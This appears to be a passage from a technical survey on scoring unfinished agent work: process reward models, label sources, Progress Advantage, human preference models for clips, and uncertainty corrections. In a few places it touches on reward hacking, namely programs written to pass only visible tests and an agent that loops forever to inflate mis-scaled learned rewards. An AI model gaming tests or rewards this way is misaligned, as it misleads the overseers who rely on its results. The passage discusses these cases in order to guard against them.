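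| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Right answers when choosing among eight solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so comparing them is cleaner. The scorer trained on labels from sampling was the worst at finding errors, even though it had as much training data as the one trained on the judge's labels and over three times as much as the one trained on human labels. On solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, a scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in only 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

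The last column has the opposite order. The differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than any of these scorers, at 66.2%. But the order makes sense if models trained on labels from continuations learn to forecast right answers, while models trained on human labels learn to check reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by keeping only the examples where the sampled labels and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A model of the same size, trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5.

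A second source of disagreement is self-correction, where the finisher repairs the wrong step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven finishers with human verdicts on the same steps and found only 61–67% agreement. They then used a language model to find continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to 67–71%.

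Xie and colleagues treat both self-correction and later blunders as noise. Like the similar objection from Jia and colleagues, this is fair for judging a step but not for forecasting. For example, attempt A's three successes presumably came from continuations in which the agent discovered that the diagnosis was wrong. Under Xie and colleagues' correction, A would score 0 out of 16, which is a better measure of whether the diagnosis is right but a worse estimate of how often the agent will fix the bug from that point.

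The crossed-out sixes are a more serious problem for a forecaster. The forecast is accurate, since the work will end in 1/4, but the outcome measure misses something the evaluator cares about. More continuations can't fix that. The evaluator needs a stricter test of the finished work, such as a check of the whole proof or, for code, hidden tests that catch a program written to pass only the visible ones.

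Good final tests can also improve the labels on partial work. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scores programs one function at a time, using continuations to estimate each partial program's chance of passing. It then gradually adjusts these noisy estimates so that a scorer trained on them better predicts test results for complete programs. On 131 recent programming problems, using this scorer to choose among eight programs solved 80.9%, compared with 79.4% for a scorer trained only on finished programs, a difference of about two problems.

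### Who finishes the work, and with what budget

Attempt B shows how much V can depend on the finisher and the budget. The table gives invented values for three finishers. The ideal finisher never makes an avoidable mistake, and the shortest fix from here takes four steps.

| Finisher | V with 20 steps left | V with 5 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker, cheaper model | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The agent itself | 0.63 | 0.20 |
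| An ideal finisher | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three steps left, all three values would be zero. None of these numbers is more correct than the others, because they measure different things.

To choose which attempt to continue, or whether to stop, the evaluator needs to estimate each attempt's value given who will actually finish it and the budget left. The finisher is usually the agent itself. If an engineer will take over in the morning, the estimate should be based on the engineer's abilities, and the best attempt to keep may be one the agent would ruin. Assuming a better finisher than the work will get makes every estimate too high.

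The weaker model takes little compute to run. If even a weak model can complete the work from some prefix, most of the hard part must already be done. Its failures are much less informative than its successes, because they may only reflect its own limits. Some training methods deliberately use a separate model, called a prover policy, to finish the work.

The ideal finisher is useful for assigning blame. If an attempt's value under it falls from 1 to 0 at some step, that step did damage that nobody could have repaired in the remaining budget. But it can't rank A and B. With 20 steps left, it would discard A's wrong diagnosis and start again, so both attempts have a value of 1. Nobody can sample from an ideal finisher, but a hard label from a strong model with many tries is a rough substitute, because it indicates whether success is possible at all.

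A stronger finisher does not always give better labels for step correctness. It is less likely to fail after correct steps and so mark good work as bad, but more likely to recover from incorrect steps and so mark bad work as good. On a sample of 50 problems, *Athena* (2025) found that labels from a 7-billion-parameter model were 78.2% accurate and those from a 72-billion-parameter model 83.4%. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, however, general-purpose models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters agreed with the human verdicts slightly less often than a mathematics model of 1.5 billion.

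*Athena* keeps only the steps on which the weak and strong finishers agree, and 94.1% of those labels were accurate. But the discarded steps are likely to be the difficult ones, so the remaining data may be least useful for improving a scorer on the cases where it is weakest.

### Work that nobody can replay

Sampling from a prefix requires returning to it, which is impossible in many environments where agents act. An agent that has emailed a customer can't unsend the email to sample another continuation. People also react differently each time, and websites change. A simulated customer or a copy of the database allows replay, but then K/N estimates the value in the simulation.

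Recorded runs can partly fill the gap. Temporal-difference learning needs only records, and so does a classifier trained to predict the outcome from the prefix. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use a method of this kind for robots. They compare how often a given action in a given situation occurs in successful and in failed runs, and score it by

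log( frequency in successes / frequency in failures )

The score is positive if the action is more typical of success than of failure. Bayes' rule links the score to V, because the odds of success after an action equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of the action's frequency in successes to its frequency in failures. Suppose 40 of 100 recorded runs succeeded, and the action occurs in 30% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Then 12 successes and 6 failures contain the action, so 67% of the runs with it succeeded.

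Robots rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so Tsao and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier instead of by counting. They train the classifier to tell the steps of successful runs from those of failed ones. Adding this score to the ordinary reward roughly halved the training that a large pretrained robot model needed. Their proof that the extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This is only roughly true of real robots, but the method also worked on them.

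In old records, an action may be common in successful runs because it helps, or because agents take it mainly on easy tasks. Replay would separate the two explanations by resuming the same piece of work with and without the action, but the records alone may not. An estimate from records is also based on the agents that produced them, so it may be wrong for a newer agent.

### Progress Advantage

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Progress Advantage, a method for scoring an agent's steps without replay, labels or extra training. The method compares a language model after reinforcement learning (the *trained policy*) with the same model before that training (the *reference policy*). If training made the model more likely to take a certain step in a certain situation, that step presumably tended to earn reward.

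The mathematics makes this exact under certain assumptions. Reinforcement learning for language models often maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. For each action the penalty is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the two policies give the action, and β sets how much drift costs. The policy that maximizes this total is

π*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp( Q(h, a)/β ) / Z(h)

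where Z(h) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy starts from the reference policy and shifts probability toward actions with a high action value Q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log( π*(a|h) / π_ref(a|h) ) = Q(h, a) − β log Z(h)

Substituting this into the definition of the state value shows that β log Z(h) is V(h). The right-hand side is therefore Q − V, the advantage. If β is 0.1 and training raised the probability of an action from 0.2 to 0.6, the advantage is 0.1 × log 3 ≈ 0.11. If training lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, the advantage is about −0.14. The derivation still holds when the environment responds unpredictably, because Q averages over the possible responses.

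This differs slightly from the advantage defined earlier because Q and V here include the penalty for drift as well as the reward. As a result, the advantages of the trained policy's own actions average more than zero. The reward may also have included politeness or formatting along with success, depending on what the developer used in training. For both reasons, an advantage of 0.11 doesn't mean that the chance of success rose by 11 percentage points.

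To score a run, Oh and colleagues pass its record through both models and, for each token the agent wrote, take the difference between the two models' log probabilities. They combine these token scores into step scores, and the step scores into one score for the run. In their main test, an agent attempted each task eight times, and they used the scores to choose one attempt. The table gives success rates in percent for two small open models, Gemma4-4B first and Qwen3.5-9B second.

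| Benchmark | Average of the eight attempts | Progress Advantage's choice | At least one success in eight | One attempt without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv4 (calling software tools) | 17.5 / 38.5 | 19.0 / 42.5 | 22.0 / 48.0 | 19.0 / 42.5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 41.6 / 26.4 | 45.0 / 42.0 | 53.0 / 49.0 | 32.0 / 21.0 |
| AgentDojo (office and banking tasks) | 38.8 / 89.0 | 43.3 / 91.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 | 48.5 / 94.8 |
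| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 34.5 / 64.8 | 48.0 / 72.0 | 58.0 / 78.0 | 34.0 / 60.0 |

The method's choice beat the average attempt in all eight cases. Averaged over the benchmarks, its choices succeeded 38.8% and 62.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% and 55.8% for the best of the other scorers, which included reward models trained for the purpose. The last column shows the results of a single attempt in which the model always wrote its most probable next token. This did better than choosing among eight attempts on AgentDojo, and equally well on BFCLv4 with a fraction of the computation.

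Oh and colleagues also tested whether Progress Advantage could separate successful runs from failed ones. On the airline tasks its AUROC was 0.72–0.87 across four models, compared with 0.52–0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On retail tasks the judge did better for three of the four models. Its AUROC there reached 0.90, while Progress Advantage's never exceeded 0.72. There were only 50 airline tasks, and the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.96 for one model. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement.

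These results are also somewhat optimistic, because for each setting Oh and colleagues reported the best of 25 ways to combine token scores into a score for the run, such as taking the mean, the minimum or the last value. With one fixed combination for each kind of test, the method still ranked first of eight at choosing attempts, and it ranked second at predicting success, behind the Claude judge.

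The right reference policy is also hard to obtain. Developers rarely release the exact version from which reinforcement learning started, so most of the tests used the base model as a stand-in. To measure the effect of this substitution, Oh and colleagues trained a small model themselves on two puzzle games and had the method choose among 128 attempts at each puzzle. In Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, the method chose a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with the stand-in. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, every version of the reference did about equally well, and all fell far short of perfect choice. The advantage measures how good a move was when the agent made it, so it doesn't reflect whether the move then went as intended.

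This method is reasonable to try when choosing among several runs of an agent that can't go back, provided both versions of the model are available. Deciding whether to stop a run is harder, because it requires a probability of success, and Progress Advantage gives only a relative score. The evaluator would have to collect past runs with known outcomes and work out how often runs with each score went on to succeed. For the bug fix, where the files are easy to restore, it is simpler to pay for a dozen more continuations of attempt C.

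## What people are judging when they compare unfinished attempts

Reward models usually learn from people's choices, which are harder to interpret than a count of successful continuations. Typically, a person watches two short clips of an agent at work and picks one. Turning these picks into scores requires an assumption about what the person was comparing. They may have compared what the agent achieved during each clip, how good its decisions were, or what would probably happen next.

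The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to clips instead of complete texts:

P(the person picks clip 1) = σ( S(clip 1) − S(clip 2) )

The dispute is about S, the quantity that the person compares.

### Three models of a choice

Suppose a clip has n steps and step t earns reward rₜ. V* and Q* are the state and action values if the remaining steps are done optimally, counting only future reward.

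*Partial return* is the reward earned within the clip:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Most systems that learn from clips use this as S. *Regret* measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

regret = the sum over all steps of [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the situation before step t and aₜ is the step taken. Each term is an advantage with its sign reversed, so some authors use *cumulative advantage*, which is minus the regret. A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero. If every step has a predictable result, the sum simplifies to

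regret = V*(start) − [ r₁ + … + rₙ + V*(end) ]

*Bootstrapped return* adds a forecast to the reward already earned:

bootstrapped return = r₁ + … + rₙ + V(end)

V has no asterisk here because it is the person's own forecast, which may be wrong.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but ends up with only a scrape. In the table, a crash has an invented penalty of 100 and a scrape has one of 5, and the second driver could not have done better than a scrape.

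| | Car heading for the wall | Car that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| V*(start) | 0 | −5 |
| V*(end) | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, with a correct forecast | −100 | −5 |

Partial return gives a higher score to the car that is about to crash, because the crash comes after the clip ends. Regret and bootstrapped return both give a higher score to the escape, which most people would also prefer.

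Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when the clips start from different positions. Suppose one coding agent takes over a nearly finished fix and carelessly lowers its value from 0.9 to 0.8, while another takes over a fix with a value of 0.2, makes no mistakes and leaves the value unchanged. The careless agent has the higher bootstrapped return but also the higher regret. If both clips start from the same position, V*(start) cancels out, and the two measures give the same ranking as long as steps have predictable results and the person's forecasts are correct. If both attempts are also finished, no future reward remains and partial return gives that ranking too, so the choice of model matters most for unfinished work.

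For the bug fix, the only reward comes when the finished code passes its tests, so attempts A, B and C all have a partial return of zero. A person who prefers A to B is probably forecasting that A will succeed. A system that assumes people compare partial returns has to attribute the choice to something in the clips, and may conclude that the person values tidy code for its own sake. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, with written reasoning, people may prefer one of two unfinished solutions because they expect it to continue well, even if neither has earned any reward yet.

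The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance, and declining it earns 0. A person who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks winning above declining and declining above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then lose money on average. A person who chooses based on regret favours the better decision even when it turns out badly, so their choices show whether the gamble is worth taking.

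### How people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. After playing the game, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

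The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which better predicted the choices. They scored each one by its average −log(probability given to the actual choice), where lower is better.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

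The last column, which converts the losses back to probabilities, shows that regret was the better model but still left much of people's behaviour unexplained. A more direct test used only pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more (a correlation of at least 0.3), so they were evidently considering more than the reward in the clip.

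Knox and colleagues then used the choices to train agents. When they split the data into small sets of roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With larger sets, both models always did. The comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return agents drove worse than agents that moved at random.

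This evidence comes from one experiment, using a simple game whose rewards the participants had just learned. Every move had a predictable result, so we can't tell from it whether people were judging the van's decisions or the change in its prospects. The experiment is still a good reason to doubt partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites it when explaining why its simulated people compare whole runs instead of clips scored by partial return.

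### When learned advantage is mistaken for reward

If people choose by regret but the learning system assumes they choose by partial return, the system can still fit their choices well. Both models add up one number per step, and the numbers the system learns will be approximate advantages. The system then mistakenly treats these numbers as rewards and trains an agent to maximize their total.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that treating advantages as rewards does no harm when the advantages are exact. The best step in any situation has an advantage of zero and every other step has a negative one, so an agent that maximizes its total advantage always takes the best step. It may also learn faster than it would from the true reward, because it is penalized for each mistake immediately.

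Learned advantages contain errors, however, and choices between clips of equal length don't reveal whether the numbers are all too high or too low. Adding 0.1 to every step raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Suppose rereading a file wastes a little time, so its true advantage is −0.05, but all the learned numbers are 0.1 too high. Each rereading then adds 0.05 to the agent's total, and an agent with no step limit can get the highest total by rereading the file forever. If the numbers are too low instead, every extra step lowers the total, and the agent may end a task that it should have continued.

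Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the step with the highest number. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether going around a loop earned a positive or a negative total, and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task.

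Taking the step with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem, because a constant error affects all the options equally. Another remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task with zero reward, which gives the learned advantages a fixed reference point. In the experiments, this moved the highest advantage in each situation closer to zero but did not bring it to exactly zero.

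The same confusion may be harmless in much of the training of chat models, where people compare single replies and training favours the reply with the highest score, without adding the scores of later replies. Knox and colleagues point out that this is sensible if the score is an advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account. It would be strange if the score were a reward, because training would then ignore everything after the current reply.

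### Goals and mistaken beliefs

Regret has its own weakness, because the person must know what the best decision was. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In a version with invented numbers, the grid is a row of seven cells. The treasure in cell 7 is worth 10, each move costs 1, and the robot starts in cell 2. It moves one cell left to cell 1 in clip A, and two cells right to cell 4 in clip B.

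The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Cell 1 would then be one move from the treasure instead of six.

| Score | A, as the person believes | B, as the person believes | A, in reality | B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

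The person picks A. Suppose a learning system has the real grid and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too. Under the cumulative advantage model, going left can then be a good decision only if the person wants the robot at the left edge. The system therefore puts a large reward there, and the robot goes left and stays.

Under the bootstrapped return model, the system estimates both the reward r and the person's forecast V. A high forecast for cell 1 explains the choice without assuming any reward there. The system can then discard the forecast, keep the reward and plan a route using the real grid. The data can separate the reward from the forecast because some clips end in the same cell. Their forecasts cancel out, and any remaining preference must come from the reward.

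Marklund and Van Roy's *alignment theorem* gives the general conditions under which this works. It covers a person's preferences between futures that go on forever, including gambles over them, and is based on two axioms.

1. **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses these preferences, so that the person prefers whichever future has the higher expected total reward.
2. **Alignment.** The person has some picture of how the agent will behave and how the world works. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the future that begins with that clip and continues according to this picture.

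The picture doesn't have to be accurate. If both axioms hold, the bootstrapped return from some pair of functions r and V explains all the person's choices between clips. In any such pair, r also expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, so it doesn't matter which of these pairs the system finds.

False beliefs don't affect the ranking of endless futures because the proof measures each step's reward relative to the long-run average that the person expects. A false belief can change that average, but this shifts every step's reward by the same amount. The average is the same from every starting point only if the person believes that the effects of any clip eventually fade. Choices with permanent consequences don't obviously fit this assumption, although Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary situations to the model can extend the result to some preferences that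 violate the second axiom.

They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. The system recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place.

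The method has two important limits. If people choose by regret and have false beliefs, none of the three models, including bootstrapped return, reliably recovers their goals. The delivery van experiment doesn't rule this out, because its participants had just learned the rules of the game. The method also needs clips that contain some reward. Choices among attempts A, B and C would show only what people expect to happen, and the system would need examples of finished fixes to learn what people count as success.

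### Whose future people imagine

People who predict how a clip will continue may imagine an imperfect agent finishing it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if people prefer it because they assume perfect driving, training may teach an imperfect car to take that road, and the car will drive off it.

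Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the ideal finisher in the regret formula with the agent the person has in mind. In their study, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their choices. Their theory also implies that assuming perfection is often a mistake, and that people should judge by what the agent will be able to do after learning from their choices.

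Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a model that lies between partial return and regret. The person adds up the reward in the clip and then forecasts how the agent they are watching will do from there:

S(clip) = reward before the last step + Q(last step) + error

Q is the action value for the agent in the clip, and the error is the person's mistake in estimating it. Estimating Q is easier for people than estimating regret, because someone who has watched an agent for a while can guess what it will do next without knowing the ideal move.

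The model can also be used to choose the clip length. Later rewards count for slightly less, so an error in forecasting what follows a clip matters less when the clip is longer. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, the error keeps 96% of its weight in a five-step clip and 61% in a 50-step clip. But 1,000 steps of viewing provide 200 five-step clips or only 20 50-step clips, and fewer clips mean noisier estimates. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the total amount of viewing. A program made all the choices in these tests, using the rewards that actually followed as its forecast, so the tests don't show how well people can forecast.

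### Teaching people to follow a model

A researcher can try to make people follow a chosen preference model instead of looking for the one that best describes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this, mostly with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question.

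| Method | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small but significant | Not significant |

Researchers can display the number only if they already know the true rewards, in which case they hardly need people's choices. Training is more practical, but the training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already chose roughly in line with regret.

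The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Agents trained on answers to either reworded question reached near-optimal driving more often than agents trained on answers to the neutral one, even though the regret wording did not significantly affect people's choices.

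In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad result. This let them separate regret from the change in expected return, which is the reward in the clip plus the change in value from start to end, including luck. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the van ended up. The question didn't significantly move people's choices toward the change in expected return, but it did move them toward regret. With only ten people per group, this result is tentative, but it suggests that a question can change people's answers in a way its author didn't intend.

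### Wording the question

An evaluator asked "Which attempt do you prefer?" may answer with a forecast, a judgment of the agent's decisions, or approval of the way the agent works. A more specific question can name the quantity wanted. For the bug fix, the questions might be worded as follows.

| Quantity wanted | Question |
|---|---|
| Reward already earned | If both agents stopped now, which version of the code would be more useful as it stands? |
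| Quality of the decisions | Given what each agent knew at the time, which made better choices? Ignore luck and the state of the code when it started. |
| Expected final value | If this same agent continues each attempt for up to 20 more steps, which is more likely to pass all the tests? |

The last question specifies the finisher, the budget and the definition of success because evaluators will otherwise assume their own. Showing evaluators a few of the agent's past runs, including how they ended, would give them a more realistic idea of its abilities. They should also have a "can't tell" option, as in the delivery game, so they don't have to guess.

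Nobody has tested these wordings, and the experiments suggest that wording alone has a modest effect. Evaluators' answers are therefore worth checking on pairs where different readings of the question lead to different choices. Attempts A and B are a good test pair because A looks better but B did far better in the trial continuations. If people asked for a forecast keep choosing A, they may have misunderstood the question or be unable to spot the wrong diagnosis. Telling them the diagnosis is wrong and asking again would help show which.

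Asking about decisions and results separately can also help. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where partial return is higher for winning than for losing, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a bad decision. Deciding whether to stop a run requires a probability rather than a ranking, so a better question is "Out of 100 continuations by this agent, how many would pass all the tests?" The answer is an estimate of V that can be checked by running trial continuations.

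## Allowing for doubt about the estimate

When there is little evidence, the evaluator can penalize uncertainty, add a bonus for it, or run more trials. The best response depends on the source of the uncertainty and the consequences of an error.

### Chance and ignorance

V already includes the risk that the work will fail, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty, or chance. Doubt about V itself is *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance. Running more trial continuations reduces doubt about V but doesn't change the risk of failure.

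For a pass-or-fail outcome the two add up exactly. Write p for the unknown true value of V, and μ for the average of p over everything the evaluator thinks it might be. Then

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the total variance of the outcome. On the right, E[p(1 − p)] is the part due to chance and Var(p) is the part due to ignorance of p. The total depends only on μ, so it is the same for a well-tested 60% as for a guess of 60%, and penalizing it doesn't separate good evidence from bad.

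Penalizing risk makes more sense when outcomes vary by degree than when work can only succeed or fail. Suppose one research project will certainly be worth 5 points, while another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Both have an expected value of 5, so favoring the certain one is a preference for safety. A company that needs one usable result by Friday may well have that preference. A funder with fifty independent projects has little reason for it, because good and bad luck will mostly cancel out.

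Penalizing uncertain scores guards against errors in the estimate. These errors may not cancel out, since an evaluator who overrates one kind of project will probably do so repeatedly.

An evaluator can easily measure its ignorance when it has a count of trials, but a language model judging a step has no such count. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a judge model write out its reasoning about the same step ten times. They measured how much its verdicts varied using entropy, which is zero when the verdicts all agree and highest when they split evenly. On 1,152 steps of mathematical solutions, the judge's wrong verdicts had higher entropy than its right ones 68% of the time (an AUROC of 0.68). Asking the model how likely its verdict was to be true gave an AUROC of only 0.33, worse than guessing. Variation among repeated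 judgments is therefore a usable but weak warning sign, and it cannot reveal a mistake that the judge makes all ten times.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the evaluator's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an evaluator who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse*. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but picking the highest favours estimates that err upward.

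The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then gets the highest estimate more often. The table gives the disappointment and the gap between true values in standard deviations of the estimates. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the disappointment too small in the original paper (0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1).

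| Gap between the true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

More options make the problem worse. If all options have the same true value, the highest of 30 estimates is on average about 2.0 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 too high. Suppose an evaluator has 30 open attempts, each with a true 50% chance of success, and tries four continuations of each. There is an 86% chance that all four continuations will succeed for at least one attempt. If one does this well, the evaluator will continue it, expecting almost certain success, but it will fail half the time.

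Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a belief about how values are spread before any trials, and updates it with the results. For success rates the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which acts as if the evaluator had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After K successes in N trials, the estimate becomes

(K + a) / (N + a + b)

This correction moves every estimate toward the prior's average, and moves those with few trials the most. If the prior is right, it removes the average disappointment completely, because the corrected estimate is the average true value of all work with the same record, and being the highest in the group doesn't change that average.

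A wrong prior corrects too little or too much. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It would lower the estimate for the lucky attempt above only from 1.00 to 0.83, because it allows for excellent attempts when all 30 were ordinary. A prior based on the agent's past runs would do better. Companies that test many changes to a website and keep the apparent winners tend to overestimate them in the same way. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its correction, tested at Meta, reduced this bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

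### Attempts A, B and C with a prior

With a uniform prior, the three attempts at the bug fix come out as follows.

| Attempt | Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean less two deviations | Mean plus two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 16 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| B | 10 of 16 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.02 |

C ranks first on the mean, but B ranks first after a deduction of two standard deviations. With a bonus for uncertainty instead, C is further ahead than it is on the mean. C's score of 1.02 is then impossible as a probability, but only the order matters here. An evaluator who prefers a limit that stays between 0 and 1 can use the 10% quantile, the value that V has a 10% chance of falling below. This is 0.46 for B and 0.42 for C, so B again ranks above C.

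The ranking of B and C therefore depends on the size of the deduction. B overtakes C once the evaluator subtracts more than about 0.84 standard deviations, and the evaluator cannot tell from the trial results whether the right number is 0.5 or 2. Given these results and the uniform prior, there is a 62% chance that C is better than B. Someone who wants the bug fixed, and for whom every failed run is equally bad, should choose C.

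The prior deserves more attention than the penalty. Suppose that in earlier runs this agent went on to fix 30% of bugs from comparable points, and the evaluator gives that history the weight of ten trials (a = 3, b = 7). The estimates become 0.23 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.43 for C. B now leads even without a penalty, because C's four trials are too few to show that it is much better than this agent's usual work.

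More trials may be better than either adjustment. Under the uniform prior, an evaluator who applies the two-deviation penalty picks B and succeeds 61% of the time on average, while one who adds the bonus picks C and succeeds 67% of the time. A third evaluator, who runs twelve more continuations of C to match B's 16 and then picks the attempt with the higher mean, succeeds 70% of the time. The new results have a 28% chance of putting B ahead, and the gain comes from avoiding C in those cases. Twelve continuations are a lot to run for three percentage points on one bug, but may be worthwhile if the choice affects a hundred similar ones.

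### Pessimism and optimism

Reinforcement learning uses both penalties and bonuses, in different situations. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and can't try anything new. Some actions appear only a few times in the records, and a few of those will look excellent by luck. An agent that maximizes estimated value will choose them, and no new experience will correct the mistake. Many offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of actions that the records cover poorly, which is called pessimism.

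An agent that can try things and learn from the results has good reason to be optimistic. It will try an option it overrates, see it fail and lower the estimate, but it may never try an option it underrates, and then that estimate never improves. With a bonus for uncertainty, the agent tries the options it would learn most from.

By the same reasoning, an evaluator can score attempts optimistically when choosing which to test next, since a wrong choice wastes only a few trials. Pessimistic scores are better for a commitment that the evaluator can't reverse or check, especially when the prior is doubtful. If the evaluator trusts the prior and all failures are equally bad, it can use the corrected mean without either adjustment.

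### Search guided by an unreliable scorer

A search that scores prefixes at every step makes this choice hundreds of times. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared such a search with sampling many complete solutions. Their search repeatedly generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution, scored the results with a *verifier* (another name for a scorer of this kind), and kept a fixed number of the best. They measured the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct.

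The table gives guided search's lead over plain sampling, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The verifier estimated each prefix's chance of success. Its training covered all difficulty levels in every row but the last.

| Problems | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
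| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guidance improved results when there was a single solution, but with 32 solutions plain sampling did better at every level, even though the search had generated and discarded many more steps. A process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels trailed plain sampling by even more at 32.

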